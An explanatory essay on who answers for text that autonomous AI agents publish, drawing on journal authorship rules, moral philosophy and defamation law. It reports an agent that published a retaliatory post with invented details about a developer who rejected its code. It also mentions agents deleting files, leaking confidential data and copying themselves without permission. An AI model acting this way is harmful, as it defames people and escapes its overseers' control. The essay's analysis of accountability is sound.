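# Who is the author of record when an autonomous agent publishes

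## What authorship commits a person to

The person named as author gets credit for the work and is the one readers approach when the text turns out to be wrong. Journals, universities and newspapers rely on having such a person whenever they correct an article, retract a paper or discipline its writer. Autonomous agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and take actions without a person approving each one. Some now publish posts, news articles and research papers, which makes it unclear whom readers should approach about errors.

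Suppose that overnight an agent writes and posts an article wrongly reporting that a clinic has lost its licence. This is unreviewed publication, meaning that no person examined the substance of the text beforehand. The clinic wants somebody to check the claim, correct the page and perhaps pay for the damage, but no person wrote the article or read it before it was posted.

*Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) points readers to an article in the media outlet The Fix about "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter. The "Dr." has since been dropped, and Bloom is now labeled "AI Research Agent". The new label describes Bloom more accurately, but it still doesn't tell readers whom to contact with a complaint.

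### Writing, approving, publishing and answering

A published text involves four acts: writing it, approving it, publishing it, and answering for it afterwards. A scholar who posts an essay on a personal website does all four. At a newspaper, a reporter writes, an editor approves, and a company publishes, but each is identifiable and at least two people have read the article. When an autonomous agent publishes, software writes the text and triggers its publication, no one approves it, and no one in particular answers for it.

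In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) make a similar division, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's three speaker roles. The animator physically produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party whose position they express and who is accountable for them. When a politician reads out a speechwriter's text, the speechwriter is Goffman's author and the politician is both animator and principal. O'Driscoll and McGreal rename the composing role "designer" because in everyday use "author" covers both composing a text and taking responsibility for it. They conclude that AI can do much of the designing while a human remains the principal.

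A person who uses AI to write becomes the principal by deciding which output to keep, edit and stand behind. Nobody makes that decision when an agent runs unattended, so approval should be listed as a separate commitment of authorship. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, gives approval more weight than writing. He describes a responsible scientific author as above all someone who authorizes a paper as a fair representation of the evidence.

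Answering for a paper can also involve more than one task. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 preprints describing mathematical results from an internal AI model and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Whoever controls where a paper is posted can take it down, but may not be able to follow the argument well enough to explain what went wrong in a proof.

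### The four criteria for authorship

Medical editors have written down what they expect of an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issues recommendations for medical journals, and ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* bases authorship on four criteria:

1. A substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
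2. Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content.
3. Final approval of "the version to be published".
4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part receive a proper investigation and a resolution.

An author must meet all four criteria. A statistician who analysed the data but never saw the manuscript does not qualify, and neither does a professional writer who only polished the prose. Everyone who does meet all four should appear as an author. Anyone who meets the first should have the chance to join in drafting, review and approval, so that a senior researcher cannot shut out a junior one by withholding the draft.

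The first two criteria concern work, and the other two are commitments. Approval commits a person to one particular version of the text, and the agreement to be accountable keeps them answerable for it after publication. ICMJE adds that authors should be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part, and should have confidence in the integrity of one another's contributions.

Two further roles matter for agents. The corresponding author is the one person with primary responsibility for dealing with the journal during submission, review and publication, and should remain available afterwards to respond to criticism and requests for data. The other authors keep all their responsibilities, and ICMJE advises editors to copy them into the correspondence. A non-author contributor helped with the work, for example by raising funds, providing general supervision of the research group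 or editing the language, but does not meet all four authorship criteria. These contributors should be named in the acknowledgements. Because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement of the findings, ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone named.

These rules are for medical research, which is very different from an agent's blog post, but authorship is tied to responsibility in other fields too. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) treats responsibility as a mark of authorship across non-fiction. It cites the Society of Professional Journalists, which tells journalists in its code of ethics to take responsibility for the accuracy of their work, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which expects every author to know of a paper's publication and share equally in responsibility for it.

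### What the journal rules say about AI

In January 2026, ICMJE revised its recommendations and added a section with expanded guidance on AI (ICMJE, 2026). It now tells authors not to list or cite an AI tool as an author, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It therefore holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, and ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes them ultimately responsible for reviewing AI-generated content and ensuring its accuracy.

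According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should carefully review and edit what an AI tool produces, since the output can be incorrect, incomplete or biased. They should also disclose the use of AI in the cover letter and in the work itself, describing help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or figures in the methods. Failure to disclose may require corrective action, and in some circumstances a journal may treat it as misconduct. An agent that publishes unattended could fully comply with the disclosure rule but would always break the rule on review.

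The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on ethical questions, agrees with ICMJE that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for submitted work (COPE, 2023). It adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. Human authors are fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced, and liable for any breach of publication ethics. COPE has since advised journals to retract an article if they cannot verify who its authors are, or if they have serious concerns about accountability for the research, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

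*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) finds three shared principles in the policies of COPE, Elsevier, PLOS, the ACM and others: AI systems are not authors, human authors remain responsible, and authors must disclose relevant use of AI. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 panel at which editors of statistics and medical journals endorsed much the same principles. When an audience member asked who should get the credit if a powerful system produces correct and creative research, two panellists acknowledged that AI may eventually supply a major share of the intellectual work. The panel left credit, ownership and liability unresolved for papers in which the human part is small.

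Compliance with the disclosure rule looks poor. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, cites a count by He and Bu in which roughly 70% of journals had an AI policy, but only about 0.1% of the full texts published since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure. The rate had risen to only 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025. Even full compliance would not be enough, because disclosure can reveal AI's involvement without determining who understands, endorses and answers for the resulting judgments (*When No One Owns the Judgment*, 2026).

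### Applying the criteria to an unattended agent

In the clinic example, four parties are involved in the article: the agent, its operator, the model developer and the hosting site. The operator is the person or organisation that set up the agent, gave it accounts and instructions, and can stop it. Here, the operator told the agent to cover local health news and then left it alone. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model the agent runs on. The hosting site displays whatever its account holders upload, without reviewing it. ICMJE did not write its criteria for such a case, but they can serve as a checklist.

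| Party | Substantial contribution | Drafting or critical review | Final approval | Agreement to be accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes, judging by the work alone | Yes | No: it releases the text but cannot take responsibility for it | No |
| Operator | Only if the instructions shaped the substance | No | No: never saw the text | Possible, if the operator has agreed to it |
| Model developer | No: supplied a general tool | No | No | No |
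| Hosting site | No | No | No: uploads appear without review | No: it can remove the text but has not agreed to investigate it |

No party meets all four criteria, and the parties cannot qualify jointly because ICMJE requires each author to meet every criterion. Most columns contain at least a possible yes, but the column for final approval contains none.

An operator who instructs an agent in advance to publish whatever it produces has not given the approval ICMJE asks for, because ICMJE asks for approval of a version and no version existed yet. The operator was making a decision about the agent, and could not yet judge whether this article, with this claim about this clinic, was fit to publish. The instruction may well be a reason to blame the operator later.

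The agent's entry is more debatable, because some agents check their own drafts before release, and one could call that check approval. But ICMJE says that its criteria reserve authorship for those who deserve credit and can take responsibility, and approval from a system that can't take responsibility commits nobody to anything. A reader who counts the check as approval can change that cell to a yes, but the agent would still fail the fourth criterion, so nobody in the table would qualify as an author.

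Requiring a person to click "approve" would fill the empty column, though perhaps only in name. Mirończuk argues that final approval is not sufficient where AI output shapes a scientific claim. The person must also have what he calls authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution. His practical test is whether the person can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim. They need not be able to produce the result from scratch, but they cannot treat the model's output as sufficient justification. An operator who skimmed the clinic article and approved it would still be unable to tell the clinic where the claim came from.

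### Answerability and accountability

The phrase "take responsibility" covers two things that the clinic may want. When it asks what evidence lay behind the report, it wants answerability, which means being able to give one's reasons for what a text says and to defend or revise it when asked. When it sues, it wants accountability, which means being open to consequences for the text, such as retraction, discipline or a lawsuit.

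Both terms come from moral philosophy, where philosophers disagree about how they relate. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, treats them as distinct forms of responsibility, alongside a third, attributability, which concerns what conduct expresses about a person's character. He calls people answerable when others can assess and respond to the reasons they took to justify an action, and accountable when others can sanction them for flouting the basic demands of a relationship. In his example, a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every year disappoints her, and she holds him answerable. If he carries on several affairs, she is furious and holds him to account.

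Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, the affairs differ from the flowers only in being a graver failing. To show this, she changes the first story so that the wife loses patience and rebukes her husband. She argues that the rebuke cannot have moved him from one kind of responsibility to another, because nothing about him or his conduct has changed. The terminology is also unsettled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* records several different uses of "answerability".

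Publishers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle this question. Smith allows that liability to legal punishment may have its own conditions, so the person who can explain an article may not be the one who can be penalized for it. A company could pay damages for an article that none of its staff can explain, while an unpaid volunteer who can explain every line could have no power to correct it and no money to lose. A human author can usually both explain the work and be sanctioned for it, but when an agent publishes, a complainant may have to go to one party for an explanation and another for a remedy.

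The journal rules do not separate answering for a work from facing consequences for it. ICMJE's fourth criterion uses the word "accountable", but the duty it describes, getting questions investigated and resolved, is closer to answering. COPE's sentence about liability concerns consequences. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, takes COPE's references to responsibility to mean answerability and finds two possible readings of ICMJE's criterion. On the strict reading, an author must be able to account for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Levy believes that many human authors on large medical studies would fail this test, because no single person understands every part. On the loose reading, an author need only be able to set up procedures for checking the work. Levy considers this too undemanding, because a research coordinator with no part in the study could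 do it.

The significance of the operator's "possible" in the table depends on the reading. An operator who promises to look into complaints, and has someone check the sources when one arrives, satisfies the loose reading. On the strict reading, the promise counts only once the operator has learned enough about the article to defend it.

### When no human submits the work

ICMJE's rules on AI apply to a process that a person starts. Journals ask about AI at submission, authors answer in a cover letter, and a corresponding author deals with the editors. Because particular humans have already put their names forward, ICMJE can go from the premise that chatbots cannot be responsible to the conclusion that humans are. Outside a journal, that conclusion does not follow, because a machine's inability to bear responsibility does not show that any given person bears it. An agent that posts to a website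 submits nothing to an editor, so the rules exclude it as an author without identifying who the author is.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, narrows the gap a little by assigning these scientists three duties: to oversee and manage the agents carefully, to disclose what the agents contributed, and to address questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. An operator who has walked away has already breached the duty of oversight. The clinic would still need to know whether the duty to address questions survives that breach, and whether it binds people who are not scientists.

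The clinic lacks an author of record, an identifiable person or body publicly named as answering for a published text, including its accuracy, correction and withdrawal. This is a working definition, not a term from the journal rules. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) gives a similar position to authors in general, who must be able to defend a work, respond to challenges, revise or retract the content, and bear the consequences, but it reserves that position for a human. An author of record may also be an organisation, whereas ICMJE expects a group that signs a paper to identify the individual members who take responsibility. The author of record need not have written any of the text. This makes the role close to that of the guarantor, the contributor who accepts responsibility for a whole work, but it also leaves the definition open to the problem of ghostwriting, in which the names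 on a paper conceal who wrote it.

There are four competing positions on who, if anyone, can be the author of an agent's text. The first is that the operator is the author, because the operator started the agent and can stop it. The second is that the publisher is the author. O'Driscoll and McGreal regard the publisher as an additional principal because it has editorial power over what it releases. The third is that the agent itself is the author, which Levy thinks we may have to accept if authorship requires only a substantial intellectual contribution. The fourth is that a text no person has read has no author, whatever name appears on it, because nobody is in a position to defend what it says.

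## The MJ Rathbun case: an agent publishes an attack on a developer

In February 2026 an autonomous agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. For six days, nobody came forward to take responsibility for the post. The case is unusually well documented, because Shambaugh wrote four long posts about it and the agent blogged about its own actions. But the only direct testimony on whether a person ordered the attack comes from an anonymous operator.

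### The rejected code and the post

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer with little supervision. It submitted a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can merge or close, on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. The change replaced one way of stacking arrays of numbers with a faster one in three files, and the agent reported that the operation took 36% less time.

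Shambaugh closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires new code to involve a human who can show that they understand the change, because coding agents have brought volunteers a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. In his second post, Shambaugh says that he had found the speed-up himself and left it open so that a new programmer could learn from it, even though writing it up and measuring it took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

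The agent published its attack about two hours after submitting its code. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the steps. The agent searched Shambaugh's history on the project and found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted. It compared one of these, a 25% speed-up, with its own 36% speed-up and called the difference in treatment hypocrisy. It then wrote the post, uploaded it to its GitHub-hosted website, and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. It also planned to monitor whether Shambaugh responded.

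In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent attributed the rejection to ego, insecurity and fear of competition from AI, and called it prejudice. According to Shambaugh, the agent also presented invented details as fact and used personal information it had found elsewhere on the web. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case the next day, quotes the line "Judge the code, not the coder" from the comment that linked to the post.

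By then the agent had apologised in another post, titled *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The blogger DeepakNess quotes its promise to do better at reading project policies before contributing. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, generally from people who had followed a link straight to its blog without reading his account or the full discussion on GitHub.

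### What the operator said

The operator eventually posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh quotes it at length in his fourth post. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told the agent to set its own reminders for checking mentions, finding projects and submitting changes. They had also told it to blog frequently so they could follow its work without receiving messages. The public could therefore read the agent's progress reports to its operator before the operator did.

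The operator said they mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering an attack on Shambaugh and said they had not reviewed the post before it was published. One line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts the denials around it and is probably missing a "not". After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally.

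The operator had been more careful about their own exposure. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company, even one looking for misuse, could see everything the agent was doing.

Other people's protection depended largely on SOUL.md, the text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. This agent's file described it as "a scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to champion free speech. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. He found no sign of a jailbreak, a contrived prompt that people use to get around a model's safety training.

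The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, as OpenClaw's default version does. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed, and so could not say whether the agent had written them.

The operator never explained why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." By then, Shambaugh had publicly described the harm several times. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

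### Three explanations of the attack

Shambaugh set out three ways the post could have come about and gave his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval | 75% | The agent was active for 59 hours on end and produced long posts faster than a person could; the operator writes in a different style; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
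| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous and may have invented the statement; they could message the agent throughout; they waited six days to come forward; no logs are available beyond the agent's activity on GitHub |
| A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before; an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents |

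These odds are the judgement of Shambaugh, who was the target, but some of his evidence is strong. In his third post, he used GitHub data to show that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very unlikely that a person was typing everything, but it is much weaker evidence against an operator having sent a single message during those eight hours. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. The speed and style of the writing indicate that a machine composed the text, but not whether anybody asked for it.

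Shambaugh also notes that the personality file in the operator's statement matches the one the agent published, apart from a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the agent's blog, so the match is hardly independent confirmation. The agent's later behaviour is better evidence, because a troll would have had little reason to arrange a prompt apology and then stop, and an attentive operator would probably have taken the attack down after the apology.

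The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality file and neglected the agent, or the agent may have edited the file gradually until it became combative. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, because some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes and others read like AI prose. The agent's own account of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," doesn't settle the question.

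Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little to future targets, because personalised attacks are now easy to produce whoever starts them. But it matters a great deal for authorship. If the operator ordered the post, they approved its purpose and perhaps its substance, and the agent was their writing tool. If a person was posing as an agent, the post has an ordinary anonymous author. The first explanation is the only one in which no person approved the text. Outsiders could not establish which explanation was true, and the operator's statement does not settle it, because an operator who had ordered the attack could have issued the same statement.

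### The false quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February, two days after the attack, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about it under the names of Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives one example, a supposed warning from Shambaugh that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace.

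Shambaugh objected on his blog, and Ars took the article down the same Friday, according to 404 Media. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) puts the removal two days later, but an Ars staff member announced it in the site's forum on Friday, in a message that a reader copied into the comments on Shambaugh's second post. On Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a note confirming that an AI tool had generated the quotations. He apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

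Edwards gave his own explanation that day. He said he was ill with a fever and tried an AI tool meant to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused, apparently because the post discussed harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for Shambaugh's words and did not check it against the original. Shambaugh had reasonably guessed that a chatbot made up plausible quotations because it could not read his site, which blocks AI scrapers, and it took an account from Edwards, who had done the work, to correct that.

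Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards accepted full responsibility, said Orland had played no part in the error, and lost his job by the end of the month. Ars also promised readers a guide to how it uses AI, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* (2026) lists the newsroom policy Ars later published.

Ars had removed the whole article, and some readers took the retraction to mean that the story of the attack was false. Shambaugh therefore asked Ars to restore the text and state the specific reason for the retraction. He still saw the episode as an example of accountability working. The editor's statement drew more than 1,300 comments, and the commenters knew who was responsible for the error.

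The two cases differed mainly in whether the publisher corrected what it had published, rather than in how quickly it responded. Ars withdrew its false quotations within hours and explained how they had got there. The agent apologised within about a day, sooner than Ars did, but it left the attack in place, and Shambaugh had to publish the rebuttal himself.

### Questions for any proposed author of record

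Anyone who names an author for an agent's text should be able to say whom Shambaugh could have contacted on 11 February, when he had only an account name. People can set up an OpenClaw agent without registering, and Moltbook requires only an unverified X account. 404 Media's reporter wrote to an email address that appeared to belong to the agent and got no reply. Shambaugh resorted to a public appeal that offered the operator anonymity, and the operator accepted. To bring a defamation claim, he would first have had to identify the defendant.

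Once found, the operator could not explain the text either, and wrote that they did not know why the agent had decided to post it. The agent could readily generate explanations, but they were unreliable. In one GitHub comment, it discussed how far its operator was to blame but also said that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh judged the comment too confused to rely on. Within two days, Edwards could explain where his quotations had come from, but nobody involved in this case could do the same for the invented details.

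The agent could edit its own site, the operator could post to it, and GitHub hosted it, so any of them could have taken the attack down. Yet it stayed online after the apology, and outsiders tried to force the agent to remove it. Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* reported on 15 February that the agent was blogging about a pull request that would make it either delete its criticism of Shambaugh or lose access to OpenRouter, a service that connects software to AI models. Shambaugh later asked GitHub not to delete the account because, as with the Ars article, he wanted a public record to survive. A correction that keeps the text available requires someone willing to write it as well as someone able to edit the page.

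The incident mostly harmed people who had not set the agent running. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a reply. He thought he had come through it well only because he was unusually prepared, because he already understood these agents and had removed his personal information from data brokers. Edwards lost his job over quotations he had openly admitted to mishandling. The operator gave up an experiment and remained anonymous.

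## The view that the person running the agent is the author

On this view, the operator is the author because they are the only person who both brought the article about and can bear the blame for it. In the clinic example, the operator chose to run an agent, set its subject, let it publish and never stopped it, and nobody else made those decisions. The agent composed the text, but blaming it achieves nothing, because it cannot pay damages, lose its job or feel ashamed.

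Adam Schiavi, an intensive care doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that the operator is responsible. He warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the bot for something they set in motion. He proposes that every public agent work within an "authority envelope", a set of limits on what it may do, to whom and with what data. General permission to use email would be too broad, but an agent could be allowed to send certain kinds of message to particular recipients for a set purpose. A publicly named person, the "human-of-record", authorises the envelope and remains answerable even if the agent acts outside it. Otherwise, an operator could disown the actions that people are most likely to complain about.

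David Resnik, Mohammad Hosseini and Pennock make a moral argument in *Frontiers in Genetics*. They distinguish causal agency, the capacity to make things happen, from moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it. The parent may be, as a moral agent who had a duty to supervise the child and helped cause the damage by failing to do so. An autonomous agent is like the child, and its operator is like the parent.

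The argument depends on the operator having a duty to supervise the agent. People generally accept that parents must watch their children in shops, but there is no settled expectation that someone who runs a blogging agent at home must watch it. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock therefore spell out what the duty involves for one group of operators, scientists who use agents for research.

### Oversight, disclosure and accountability

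Oversight comes first because people in complex organisations tend to shift responsibility onto someone or something else, and an agent that works alone makes this tempting. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock advise scientists to treat an agent like a graduate student or postdoc, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback throughout the project. They acknowledge the complaint that so much checking defeats the purpose of using an agent, but they answer that scientists should not sacrifice rigour and accountability for speed. They cite agents that have deleted files, shared confidential information and copied themselves without permission.

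The duty of disclosure covers the agent's name, model and version, and what it did, such as whether it designed an experiment or only ran one. These details can go in the methods section, where scientists already describe their microscopes and statistical software. They help other researchers assign credit and reproduce the work, and they give investigators a record if something goes wrong.

After publication, the scientist is accountable for the paper. They answer questions from colleagues and the press, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct. If the agent invented data or copied someone's text, the scientist is morally responsible and may also be legally liable.

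All three duties depend on a scientist who is paying attention. The paper opens with an imagined researcher who gives an agent a project, returns two weeks later to a draft, reads it, revises it, approves it, and only then tells the agent to submit it. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock place today's research agents at a stage where the system has considerable autonomy but people still supervise it. The next stage has no substantial supervision. An operator who lets an agent publish overnight has moved it to that next stage, even if its abilities are limited.

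Critics have asked what should happen when an agent does almost all the work and the humans contribute only a few suggestions, so that nobody qualifies as an author. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock would require the humans to do more from the start or, as a second-best remedy, to add something of value later by auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or repeating the experiments. They would not name the agent as an author. Their position is narrower than the claim that the operator is the author, because they hold the operator responsible for the work in every case but grant authorship only to an operator who has contributed enough to it.

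### Credit for work that someone else wrote

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025) gives the best argument that a person can author a text without writing any of it. It compares two professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some citations, and Charlie writes a draft. She criticises it, he revises it, and she checks the argument and the references before adding her name as senior author. Jones does exactly the same with a language model she also calls Charlie.

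Smith wrote none of the words, but she meets all four ICMJE criteria, and academics routinely accept people like her as authors. Jones made the same contribution, so she must be an author too. One could deny that Smith is an author because she wrote nothing. Hurshman and colleagues reply that requiring every author to write would exclude thousands of people who gathered and interpreted data for large studies, such as a paper on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 15,000 co-authors. One could also object that Smith is training a junior colleague and Jones is not. Hurshman and colleagues accept that this matters, but they treat it as a reason to value human collaboration, not as a difference in what each professor contributed to her paper.

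The analogy does not apply to an operator who neither directed the text nor read it. Suppose Smith had hired Charlie, told him to publish whatever he liked about bioethics, and gone on leave. Nobody would call her the author of his papers, because he would be their author. If a language model replaced Charlie, Smith would contribute no more than before, and the papers would have no plausible author.

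Hurshman and colleagues do not extend their argument this far. They hold that someone who did not draft a text must critically review it to be its author, and they accept that some irresponsible users of language models are not authors. Jones probably has to check more than Smith does, because a model may make mistakes that a competent postdoc would not. They also consider the objection that a machine's text expresses nobody's intention, and suggest that Jones can supply the intention by reviewing the draft and agreeing that it expresses what she wants to say. The clinic's operator never saw the article, so they could not have agreed to it in this way.

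Some operators do part of what Jones did. One who told the agent to look into a particular clinic's licence and listed the records to search, but never read the result, still falls short of authorship. One who set only a broad topic but vetted each article before release has a much better claim, particularly if the vetting changed what the articles said. Naming the absent operator would be closer to guest authorship, in which a paper lists an author who did too little of the work.

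### The responsibility gap

The main objection to holding the operator responsible is that the operator may have been unable to foresee or control what the agent wrote. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the general argument in 2004 and called the problem a responsibility gap. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict, so nobody has enough control to be responsible for the harm it causes. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* describes the same worry about research agents, whose errors may leave no human clearly responsible.

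Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, explain why agents are hard to predict. Both an agent's intermediate steps and its final output are probabilistic, and its behaviour also depends on earlier exchanges with the user. Two researchers who ask the same agent about climate policy may receive different reports, one based on economics papers and the other on political ones, because the agent happened to find different journals. An agent may even use sources that contradict its user's explicit guidance. Mukherjee and Chang add that human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate. The operator of MJ Rathbun had this difficulty with the agent's instructions themselves, and could not tell when certain lines had entered its personality file.

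Someone who asks an agent for health news cannot foresee a false report about one clinic's licence, which is a good objection to blaming them for that particular sentence. But they can foresee that an agent publishing articles about real businesses, without anyone reading them first, will eventually publish something false about one of them. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock similarly consider it reckless to conduct research with AI without reviewing the output. US federal rules allow an institution to find misconduct when a researcher acted recklessly, even without intent or knowledge. The three writers admit that such a charge would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on how to distinguish reckless use from merely negligent use.

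Their other reply is less convincing. They concede that we do not usually hold senior researchers fully responsible for their students' misdeeds, but say that holding no one responsible here is "morally indefensible". That may be a reason to hold somebody responsible, but it isn't a reason to choose the operator.

A better reply is that people can take on responsibility before they know what they will have to answer for. An employer may have to pay when a delivery driver injures a cyclist, even if the employer trained the driver well and could not have predicted the accident. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they did not foresee. In both cases, the responsibility comes with a role that the person chose and benefits from, and whose risks they can insure against. Schiavi's human-of-record takes on a role of this kind by authorising the agent.

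An operator could do the same by publishing their name and promising to deal with complaints. The promise would make them accountable and give the clinic someone to write to, even if they could not yet explain the article. But some operators, like MJ Rathbun's, will not make that promise. The law would have to impose the role on them, just as it makes employers liable for their drivers whether or not they agree to be.

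### Being liable without being the author

An employer can pay for an employee's mistake without having made it. Intellectual property law makes a similar distinction. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock point out that US companies can own patents but patent law does not recognise them as inventors. A company can count as the author of a copyrighted work, but only if it contracts with humans to create it.

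Defamation law also divides responsibility among people who did different things. Section 1 of the UK's Defamation Act 1996, headed *Responsibility for publication*, defines an author, an editor and a publisher for the purposes of a defence. Scotland has since repealed the section. Parliament passed the Act long before anyone ran an autonomous agent, so the last column below is an inference from the wording.

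| Role | Definition in section 1 | Operator of an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The originator of the statement, unless they did not intend its publication at all | Doubtful: intended to publish articles, but did not originate this statement |
| Editor | A person with editorial or equivalent responsibility for the content or for the decision to publish it | Probably: decided to let the agent publish everything |
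| Publisher | A person whose business is issuing material to the public and who issues the statement in the course of that business | Only if publishing is their business |

The operator fits the definition of an editor better than that of an author. The distinction hardly matters to a claimant, because the defence is open only to someone who was not the author, editor or publisher, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. A court judging care must consider how much responsibility the person had for the content or the decision to publish. An operator outside all three categories would still have to explain why it was reasonable to read none of the agent's output.

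The section also lists people who do not count as authors, editors or publishers, including anyone who only operates equipment or a service through which a statement becomes available. WILMap's *Defamation Act 1996 c. 31* notes that online intermediaries might try to rely on the defence. An agent's operator could claim to have only run equipment, but most providers of equipment do not choose what it will write about.

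A live broadcaster is a closer comparison. The three labels do not apply to a broadcaster that had no effective control over the person who made the statement, and an operator might compare the agent to an unruly guest. But the clinic cannot sue the agent as it could sue a guest, and the operator, unlike a live broadcaster, could have had the agent's articles held for review.

### The lawsuits over AI output

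US courts have begun to hear defamation claims over text that no person wrote. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counted at least six such suits in about two years. In the leading cases, the plaintiffs are suing AI companies rather than the operators of agents.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit unrelated to the radio host Mark Walters, and ChatGPT falsely said that Walters was accused of defrauding and embezzling from a gun-rights charity. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), her first ground was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The ABA Journal notes that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong.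 Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports her other grounds, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered damage. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges the kind of damage that Walters could not show. PPC Land reports that the company sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled their contracts. The customers had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued it.

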